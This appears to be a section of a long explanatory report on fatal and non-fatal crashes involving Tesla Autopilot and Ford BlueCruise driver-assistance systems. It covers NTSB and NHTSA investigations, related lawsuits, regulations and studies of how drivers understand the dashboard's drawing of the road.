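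The report also explained that making the brakes more sensitive to prevent these crashes could cause more braking when there was no danger, because it is hard to predict whether vehicles on crossing paths will collide. At an ordinary junction, many vehicles approach the car's path and then stop or pass well ahead of it. The partnership concluded that automatic braking was unlikely to handle crossing vehicles in the near future.

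### What Brown was doing

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against in its guidance.

This conclusion rests on several kinds of evidence. The truck driver's failure to yield is well established, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited the driver for it. The logs are direct evidence that Brown went long periods without his hands on the wheel. The NTSB inferred his inattention from his doing nothing while the truck was in plain view, and his overreliance mostly from how he had used Autopilot earlier in the trip. It acknowledged that it could not determine why he was inattentive.

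Brown had several screens in the car. Herrera lists a laptop, a monitor and a cell phone, along with a computer mount attached to the front passenger seat. The crash had knocked everything loose, so nobody could tell where it had been beforehand. The NTSB found no evidence that any device was in use, but damage made its examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive. The images it recovered from the car's camera showed an earlier, unrelated event.

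Brown may have been looking at the laptop, or at the road without noticing the trailer. He may also have seen the truck and waited for the car to slow down, perhaps after checking the display. The logs would look the same in all three cases, and only the third could involve the display.

One reassuring look at the display is unlikely to explain why Brown did not react for seven seconds. In a General Motors study that NHTSA cites, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, whether the car was controlling only its speed or both its speed and steering. If the display contributed, it more likely did so over weeks or months, by helping to persuade Brown that the car could watch the road for him. The investigation did not test this possibility.

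### NHTSA finds no defect, and the NTSB asks for limits

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE16-007, in June 2016. It covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. When the agency closed it in January 2017, it said it had found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking. The agency did not expect any such system at the time to brake for a crossing vehicle, so it did not count the failure to do so as a defect. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

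A safety risk from foreseeable misuse can also be a defect under US law, so NHTSA asked Tesla what kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. They had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep, and NHTSA was satisfied with the safeguards they had built. But it said Tesla's information about the system's limits was perhaps not specific enough, and it reminded manufacturers that they must design for inattentive drivers because people do not always read the manual.

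The report's best-known figure was a drop of almost 40% in the rate of crashes that set off the airbags after Tesla installed Autosteer. The critique *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* points to two of the report's footnotes. The rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation. Much of the comparison was therefore between different cars, and it could not show how safe the cars were while Autopilot was steering.

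NHTSA also reviewed the instrument panel and noted that Tesla's was larger and had more symbols for the system's status than those of comparable cars. Its main concern was mode confusion, in which drivers think that Autopilot is on when it is off, or the reverse. A blue or grey steering wheel icon helps prevent this. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB considered whether a driver who knew that Autopilot was on might take an empty lane on the panel to mean a clear road.

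The NTSB was more interested in where Brown had been able to use the system. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which it is designed to work. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which have entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic. But the software did not enforce this restriction. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph there, although side roads and driveways open directly onto it.

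Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out in a concurring statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, so a driver could have read the manual's warning and still thought Autopilot was suitable there. Hart also doubted that many owners read the manual, and thought some of those impressed by the car would experiment to see how much more it could do.

In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, build in safeguards that restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so. Such a restriction would also make an empty lane on the screen more trustworthy. The system would be no better at detecting crossing trailers, but it would encounter hardly any on a road without junctions. The restriction would help less with stopped vehicles, which can also block a limited-access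 road.

The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that all new highway vehicles carry radios to broadcast their position and speed to one another. With these radios, the car could have received the truck's position without recognising a trailer in a camera image. In principle, its display could have shown the truck while the truck was still waiting to turn. But this works only if the other vehicle has a radio, and NHTSA's proposed rule at the time left out heavy trucks.

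### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

A year and a half after those recommendations, Jeremy Banner, a 50-year-old software engineer, was driving a 2018 Model 3 to work on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. At 6:17 a.m., a truck with a semitrailer came out of a farm driveway on the right. It slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and crossed Banner's side of the divided highway at about 11 mph. According to the NTSB's investigation page, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 mph. The crash killed Banner. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet.

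Banner had set TACC to 69 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit, according to *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), an appeal court's opinion in the lawsuit that followed. The Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports that TACC came on 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. Autosteer was therefore on for 9.9 seconds, in which the car travelled about 305 metres. The car detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but it gave no warning. Tesla told the NTSB that about eight seconds was too short to trigger one.

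Early reports differ from the NTSB's final account, which puts the speed at 69 mph and says that Banner never braked. Levin (2019) gives the speed as 68 mph, from the NTSB's preliminary report. Gizmodo Australia, drawing on documents the board released before its final report, wrote that the car's computer had logged braking less than a second before the crash, which would have been too late to make much difference.

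Investigators had video of the truck at Delray Beach, but not at Williston. The NTSB's brief on the Delray Beach crash, much of which the AI Incident Database (2020) reprints, describes footage from the Tesla's own forward-facing camera that shows the truck coming down the driveway and crossing the highway. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

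Tesla told the NTSB that in the Delray Beach crash, Autopilot's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". At Williston, by contrast, there was no record of any detection. "Not consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others, or detected it without treating it as a danger. Tracking software usually needs several detections before it confirms an object, so Banner's screen may have shown no truck at all. It may also have shown one that flickered or appeared late, and it is not clear from the published accounts which happened.

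The truck probably blocked the car's path about as long before impact as the one at Williston did. If the two trucks were about the same length, the front of this one entered the car's path roughly three seconds before impact. Until then, a display showing an empty lane would have been correct.

### Comparing the two crashes

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors facing forward** | One camera and radar | More than one camera, and radar |
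| **Where the road was drawn** | Instrument panel behind the wheel | Touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard |
| **Light** | Clear afternoon, sun behind the car | Dark, according to the truck driver |
| **Autosteer on before impact** | About 6.2 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| **Time the driver had to see the truck** | About 7 to 10 seconds | No published figure, but enough to react |
| **Evidence of detection** | None | Inconsistent detection |

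Both crashes involved a long vehicle crossing at or near a right angle, and in both cases Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. A white trailer against a bright sky cannot explain the Delray Beach crash, which happened in the dark. The two cars had different cameras and software, so this is not a controlled comparison, and darkness may have caused its own difficulties for the later car. But together with NHTSA's track tests, the crashes suggest that the direction the truck was moving mattered more than its colour.

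The truck driver at Delray Beach, Richard Wood, also had trouble with the dark. He told investigators that two sets of headlights were coming and that the cars looked farther away than they were.

The NTSB again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. But the data from Banner's last trip are weaker evidence of overreliance than the data from Brown's. Brown had driven for most of 37 minutes without touching the wheel. Banner had turned on Autosteer about ten seconds before the crash, and Tesla said he had not used Autopilot earlier in the drive, according to *NTSB: Autopilot was in use before Tesla hit semitrailer* (2019), a report on TheTrucker.com.

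Ten seconds is very little time for a driver's attention to fade or for a picture on a screen to build false confidence, so Banner would have had to bring that confidence from earlier trips. Something may also have already caught Banner's attention, and turning on Autopilot may have been a way to free a hand for it. The lack of pressure on the wheel does not help distinguish these explanations, because it does not show where a driver is looking. The NTSB had called wheel pressure a poor measure of attention in its Williston report.

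The brief interval also limits which remedies could have worked. After Williston, Tesla shortened how long drivers could go without touching the wheel, but at highway speeds the first warning still took minutes to appear. Even under the stricter European rule that the NTSB described in 2017, with a first warning after 15 seconds, the warning would have come too late for Banner. Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have kept it from turning on. Banner might still have crashed if already distracted, but would have had to keep steering.

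The NTSB found that Tesla contributed to the Delray Beach crash by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It found that NHTSA also contributed by failing to develop a method of checking such limits, which the NTSB had requested after Williston. In December 2023, after a later NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot and accepted that the system's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

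### Missing evidence about the screens

The NTSB publishes its investigation evidence in public dockets. According to ISHN, the Williston docket contains reports on the road, the vehicles and human performance, along with a crash reconstruction, interviews and photographs. The Delray Beach docket includes the interview with Wood. The NTSB's published findings draw on this material but do not describe what either car's screen showed before the impact.

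The Williston car recorded the state of its automated systems and the distance to any lead vehicle. Tesla could perhaps have used those values, and its knowledge of the panel's software, to reconstruct roughly what the panel displayed. Outsiders could not have done this alone, because only Tesla had the tools to retrieve and interpret the data. The NTSB complained about that dependence and recommended a standard set of crash data for automated vehicles. But the data it specified concern whether the driver or the car was in control and what each of them did, so a recorder could meet the recommendation and still omit what was on the screen.

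Neither investigation reports footage of the driver's eyes. A record of the screen would show whether the display drew the lane as empty, but investigators would also need to know whether and when the driver looked at it.

### The Banner family's lawsuit

A trial might have brought out more of this evidence. Banner's family sued Tesla in Palm Beach County in August 2019, according to Fortune (2023). They argued that the Model 3 lacked an effective system for avoiding crashes and that Tesla had known this. A jury could not have relied on the NTSB's conclusions, because federal law bars the agency's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

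The trial judge allowed the family to seek punitive damages on three grounds. Tesla had known of the risk from cross traffic and neither fixed it nor warned of it adequately, while misrepresenting the technology in its advertising. It had also let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and had monitored their attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

Tesla replied that it had warned Banner repeatedly. Before first using Autosteer, Banner had to accept a message saying that it was designed for highways with a centre divider and "no cross-traffic". The manual said that TACC could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph. Tesla also described Banner as technically knowledgeable, someone who repaired cars and wrote software. If that is right, Banner was better placed than most owners to understand the system's limits. None of the warnings the court listed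 concerned the picture of the road on the touchscreen.

In February 2025, the appeal court reversed the judge's decision. Under Florida law, punitive damages require negligence serious enough for a manslaughter conviction, and Kuntz, writing for the court, found that the evidence fell short. Autopilot had met the industry and regulatory standards of its time, and Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist. The decision left the family's ordinary claims of negligence and product defect in place.

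Tesla and the family settled on confidential terms before those claims reached a jury. The settlement became known through a court filing on July 7, 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025).

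## Later crashes, government investigations and rules for displays

The Williston and Delray Beach crashes both involved trailers crossing the road, but drivers using assistance also have reason to stay alert on highways without junctions. In California in 2018, and in Texas and Pennsylvania in 2024, cars using driver assistance hit stationary objects on such highways. Most of the surviving data from those crashes show that the systems detected the objects late or not at all.

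### Culver City, January 2018

A 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck whose crew was attending an earlier collision stood diagonally across the lane ahead, with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

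The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* gives the sequence of detections. The car tracked the vehicle ahead until that vehicle changed lanes, three to four seconds before the impact. With no lead vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated from 21 mph towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before the impact, when it was less than seven metres from the truck, and sounded a collision warning. The automatic emergency braking did not activate.

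The NTSB does not report what the instrument panel displayed in the Culver City crash. If the panel drew the vehicle that the cruise control was following, it showed an icon and then an empty lane for about three seconds. The display would have been wrong from the moment the icon disappeared, because the fire truck was in the lane the whole time, whereas in the two Florida crashes an empty lane was correct until the truck entered it. In ordinary traffic, an icon that disappears as the car speeds up usually means that the road ahead has cleared.

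The driver still had time to stop. He would have needed about 26 metres, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the Williston estimate and that the car accelerated until he braked. The truck was about 35 metres away three seconds before the impact. He told investigators that he had noticed the large vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone.

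Investigators could not obtain the camera's data, so they could not tell whether the camera had failed to detect the truck or the software had not responded because the radar and camera data conflicted. As in the Williston crash, AEB needed both sensors to agree. Tesla told investigators that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

Other makers' cars have trouble with the same situation, which engineers call a cut-out. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP included it in a preliminary 2018 test of adaptive cruise control on ten models. Several models performed inadequately when they approached a stationary vehicle, according to the NTSB, and the task was harder when the vehicle ahead moved aside at the last moment.

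### Mountain View, March 2018

Two months later, a Model X on Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. It entered the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp, and hit a crash attenuator at 71 mph. Attenuators crumple to soften collisions with the end of a concrete wall, but an earlier crash had already crushed this one. The 38-year-old driver died.

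CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) gives the timing from the car's log. Until six seconds before impact, the car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. At 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the attenuator, Autosteer began to steer left towards the gore. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the cruise control no longer detected a lead vehicle and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The timeline contains no evidence that the car detected the attenuator.

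The software also found a lane where there was none. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* explains that about 3.5 seconds before the crash, the software was tracking the painted lines on both sides of the gore, with the car near the centre between them. If the panel drew the lane that the software was tracking, it showed the car centred in an empty lane. The false lane and the missing barrier would have made each other more convincing, because the lane lines, the car's position and the steering would all have agreed. Only the view through the windscreen would have shown the driver that they were wrong.

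The driver probably did not study either view. A game was active on his phone, and he neither braked nor steered, although Tesla said in a statement quoted by Digital Trends that he had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concludes that the system steered the car into the gore because of its limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the system.

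GlobalSpec reports that Tesla later gave its cars a new vision system and a collision warning based on what the company called "Driveable Space". The name suggests an early form of the idea behind the occupancy network that Tesla presented four years later.

### Two Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs using it hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio at 75 mph and one in Philadelphia at 72 mph. Neither the car nor the driver braked in either crash, and three people died in total.

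The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reproduces the Philadelphia car's unusually detailed record of what it had detected. The record covers the last two seconds at intervals of a fifth of a second. A Hyundai Elantra had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, and another car had just swerved around them.

| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded | Where the Elantra was |
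|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right, probably the car that had swerved | About 60 metres ahead |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | "No vehicle" | Between about 50 and 20 metres ahead |
| 0.4 to 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 | Less than 15 metres ahead |
| Last 0.2 seconds | A request for a collision warning | At the front bumper |

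The Ford also saved a still from its forward camera one second before the impact, in the middle of the period when it recorded no vehicle. The image had very low resolution, but the NTSB could make out a car in the lane about 100 feet away and what looked like a person standing beside it. This is the clearest published example of a car's software missing a vehicle that its camera captured, because the record and the picture come from the same moment. If the instrument panel used the same signal, it would have shown an empty lane for at least a second while a car was in front of the camera.

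Earlier detection might not have made the cruise control slow down. Ford designed it to ignore detected stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, unless the sensors have previously detected them moving. Ford did this to reduce the risk of hard braking for false objects. AEB is a separate system with no such cut-off, but it required a confidence of 5. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule, so an owner who saw a stopped car drawn on the panel at 70 mph would have had no way of knowing that the cruise control was designed to ignore it.

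In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have kept this record saved no data. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was switched on but sent no braking request. They do not show whether the car had detected the stationary Honda.

Both Fords recorded where their drivers were looking, unlike the Teslas in the earlier investigations. A camera on the steering column sorted each driver's gaze into zones, including one for the instrument panel. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three short glances. He said he had been following directions to a charging station. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver looking through the windscreen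 for five seconds, but the driver was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel. When the NTSB had another driver look at a phone held there, the system classified the driver as watching the road. The Philadelphia driver was also well over the legal limit for alcohol and travelling 27 mph above the speed limit.

Neither record shows the driver looking at the instrument panel in the last seconds before the crash, so the drivers probably didn't crash because they saw an empty lane on the panel then and thought the road was clear. Both records are too short to show whether the panel had reassured the drivers earlier in the trip.

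### Key Largo, a parked car that Autopilot had probably detected

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured Angulo.

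Accounts of the trial differ on whether the car had detected the Tahoe. Particle.news' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake* reports that the plaintiffs showed the jury vehicle data in which Autopilot had detected the parked SUV but gave no warning and did not brake. The law firm Hanson Bridgett, however, summarises the plaintiffs' case as saying that the car failed to recognise the parked vehicle. Both could be right if the software registered an object but did not treat it as something to stop for. The car probably did detect the Tahoe, because the data are more direct evidence than a summary of the lawyers' argument, although the plaintiffs chose and presented those data. The verdict did not depend on whether the car had detected it.

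Tesla said the car did not brake because McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control. That could explain the lack of braking, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing warning, since a car can sound a chime while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

The Key Largo crash differs from those in Culver City and Philadelphia because the car detected the obstacle. In this kind of failure, an icon on the display can mislead a driver more than an empty lane. Fortune (2025) reports that the lawsuit alleged McGee relied on Autopilot to slow or stop when it detected objects in its way. He was looking for his phone at the time, so what the screen displayed made no difference.

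In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Six months earlier, a Florida appeal court had ruled out punitive damages in the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Key Largo verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal.

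The parties also fought over access to the car's data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts and is harshly critical of Tesla, says the company withheld evidence of how Autopilot performed around the time of the crash. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) mentions reports that Tesla deleted some data from the moments before the crash. Without a lawsuit, the public would probably not know that detection was in question.

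### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Single crashes show that a failure can happen, but not whether it is common. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 to look for a pattern, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

By June 2022, it had examined 16 crashes into stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In most of them, the collision warning had sounded just before the impact, and AEB had acted in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the impact. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds beforehand. Most of these cars therefore detected the obstacle, as the one in Culver City did, but several seconds after a person could have. A driver who glanced at the screen during those seconds probably could not have told a late detection from a complete miss.

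NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. The agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

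These counts are good evidence that drivers were not watching the road, but much weaker evidence about the cars' perception, because NHTSA did not publish how many of the 211 obstacles the cars had detected, or when.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings to the driver more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not change the on-screen drawing of the road. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

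### Glare, fog and dust

A display can tell a driver about the limits of detection without drawing the objects the car missed. If the car detects that its cameras cannot see properly, a warning gives the driver a reason to put less trust in a lane that looks empty on the screen. The main question in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), opened in October 2024, is whether Teslas give this warning in time.

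NHTSA opened its investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation first covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, the agency widened it to about 3.2 million and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall.

By then, NHTSA was concerned about the software that is supposed to notice when the cameras are degraded. NHTSA said that in the crashes it had reviewed, this software either did not recognise the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the agency is right, these drivers had neither an icon for the vehicle nor a useful warning that icons might be missing.

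Mud on a lens and direct sun are easier for a system to recognise than fog or dust. Mud leaves a dark patch that stays put while the scene moves, and sun turns part of the image white. Fog and dust lower the contrast of distant objects until the image resembles one of an open road. A system could compare how far away it currently detects lane markings with how far away it normally detects them, but a threshold set to catch light fog would also produce many needless warnings, which drivers might learn to ignore. The designer therefore has to balance missed fog against needless warnings, just as a detection threshold balances missed objects against false detections.

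### What the crash reports leave out

Most public information about such crashes comes from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met any of several conditions, such as causing a death or an airbag deployment. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The manufacturer with the next most reports had filed 99.

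This does not mean that Teslas crash 25 times as often. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data that its cars sent automatically. Ford's data programmes do not transmit airbag deployments. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. The data collected under the order also do not include the number of miles driven with each system on, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports.

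Even complete reports could not provide a miss rate, because an investigator would also need to know how many stopped vehicles the systems had detected in time, and those encounters produce no report. The crashes in the database also cannot all be treated as perception failures. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NTSB investigators confirmed in July 2026 that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden FSD. Under the 30-second rule, a crash can count as involving a Level 2 system even though the driver had taken over from it.

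These cases are harder to tell apart because manufacturers can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them. Both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the company blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating area. The cars may have braked for false objects, or they may have stopped because the drivers had not responded to warnings, as Autopilot is designed to do. The unredacted parts fit either explanation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with crashes identified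 that November.

Even an unredacted report would not show what was on the screen. US rules do not require a car's crash recorder to store anything about Level 2 systems, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding such a requirement. The NTSB has asked for recorders to capture whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Neither this request nor the board's 2017 recommendation includes the on-screen drawing of the road. Storing the drawing would take little space, since the car could save a list of icons and their positions instead of video. Combined with gaze data like Ford's, this record could show whether a driver had looked at a lane drawn as empty before hitting something in it.

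### What the rules require a display to say

The most detailed rules for Level 2 systems are in UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. The European Union applies it, but the United States does not. The regulation requires the car to show the driver clearly whether the assistance is on, and to inform them when the system detects that it has reached a limit. Manufacturers must also explain those limits in their information for owners and must not describe the system misleadingly.

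The duty to inform the driver applies only when the system detects a problem, such as a blinded camera. It would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the software recorded no vehicle and detected no problem. When the system misses an object in this way, the driver has only the general information in the manual, and the regulation does not require manufacturers to state how often the system misses objects or which ones it misses most.

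The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026. According to Popa, the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check what it concluded about the display or the warnings.

Safety ratings also put pressure on carmakers, because a poor score can reduce sales. Euro NCAP now tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 81 mph. Its cut-out tests only go up to 56 mph, and the vehicle they reveal is still moving, so they are easier than the situation in the Culver City crash. IIHS does not rate cruise control performance. Both organisations test how well the car monitors its driver. As the NTSB describes these protocols, they award points for how the car brakes and how it responds to an inattentive driver, but none for whether the display makes clear that it can miss things.

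The monitoring rules affect displays indirectly, by limiting how long a driver can look at one. For a top rating, Euro NCAP expects a warning after a driver looks away from the road for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have warned him about the accumulated glances. Ford's system did not add the glances together, because a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset its timer. Both approaches treat looking at the display as looking away from the road.

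The United States has no binding rules or federal guidelines for how a Level 2 system should work, including what it displays. The Department of Transportation's automated vehicle policies cover only Level 3 and above. In response to the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB asked the department for guidelines that address known system limitations. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford said it would take the board's recommendations seriously, and that NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise at the time.

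A separate standard for automatic braking will apply to most new cars from September 2029, whether or not they have driver assistance. It requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight or at night, and at least to begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car meeting the standard and travelling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, might still hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. The standard also requires a warning light when the braking system detects a fault in itself, including one caused by a blocked sensor. Its tests with other vehicles cover only those ahead in the same lane, so a car could pass them and still not brake for a crossing trailer.

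## Tests of whether drivers understand production displays

No regulation or safety rating checks whether drivers realise that a display can miss things, so the evidence must come from experiments. The most relevant is the IIHS study of the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, which Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) describe in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*.

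### The Mercedes experiment

Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position, with the instrument panel in view. Each person saw either a simple or a complex panel layout, and half the volunteers first had a short introduction to the icons. After each video, the researchers asked what the adaptive cruise control and the lane centring were doing and, if either was inactive, why.

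According to IIHS, drivers could find most of the answers in two icons. A small car is green when the cruise control has detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it has not. A steering wheel is green when the car is steering and grey when road conditions have made lane centring inactive, and it sometimes flashes yellow as it changes.

| What happened in the video | What the icon showed | How people did | Effect of training |
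|---|---|---|---|
| The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead | Green car | Almost everyone understood | None found |
| The cruise control had changed the car's speed | No separate icon described | Almost everyone understood | None found |
| A vehicle ahead was still beyond the sensors' range | Grey car | Most people struggled to say what was happening | None found |
| Lane centring was temporarily inactive | Grey steering wheel | Most untrained people missed it, but many trained people noticed | More people noticed and could explain it, though many still could not say why |

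The choice between the simple and complex layouts made no difference to how well people understood the cruise control.

The result for the undetected vehicle weakens the argument that a truck's absence from the screen can warn a driver that the car may not brake. Most of the volunteers could not use such a warning, even though they were not driving and someone was asking them about the system.

They did not necessarily take the grey icon to mean a clear road. They could presumably see the vehicle in the video, so the test was whether they could reconcile the panel with what they saw. A driver who thinks the cruise control has switched off will probably brake, but one who thinks it has detected the vehicle and will soon slow down may wait. Only waiting is dangerous, but a score for correct explanations does not distinguish between these errors.

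The video also showed a mild situation, because a vehicle beyond the sensors' range usually gets an icon as the car approaches. If the software missed a crossing trailer at close range, the icon would stay just as grey, and the driver would have much less time to work out why.

### Why training helped with the steering icon

Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people notice signals that may require them to act, but not signals that show a lasting state. When lane centring drops out, the steering wheel changes colour, and a trained viewer knows where to look. But when the car approaches a vehicle it has not yet detected, the car icon stays grey, so there is no change to notice.

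Knowing what the icon means also helps more with the steering wheel than with the car. A grey steering wheel means that the car isn't steering, which is all a viewer needs to know to answer the question. A grey car icon means that the software has detected no vehicle, but there may still be one on the road. To explain the scene, the viewer has to see that vehicle, notice that the display doesn't match, and know that the sensors have a limited range. A short lesson on icons teaches little of that. Training could hardly have improved the results for videos in which the car had detected a vehicle, because almost everyone answered those correctly without it.

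The experiment found no effect, which makes a large benefit from this kind of training unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Suppose that 30% of untrained people could explain the undetected vehicle. With 40 people in each group and one answer from each, a study would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if training raised the figure to about 60%.

IIHS suggested that dealers could introduce buyers to the displays, but that depends on what the dealers know. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports that in interviews around Boston with salespeople for six brands, many described safety-critical systems inadequately or inaccurately.

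David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said manufacturers should find better ways to alert drivers when detection lapses. A car can do this when a vehicle it was following disappears over a hill, but not when it never detected the vehicle, which was the case most of the volunteers struggled with. A panel could mark how far ahead the sensors reach, which would at least help with vehicles that are out of range.

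### One system under two names

What people have heard about a system also affects what they think it can detect. Singer and Jenness tested this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity funded by motor clubs. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system and had them drive a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, whose name and badges they had hidden. Half learned about a system called DriveAssist from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about AutonoDrive from materials that stressed what it could do.

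The two versions differed in tone, but neither left out important safety information or said anything false. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video read the section on limitations quickly and flatly. Real advertising can be similar. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes television commercials for Super Cruise in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

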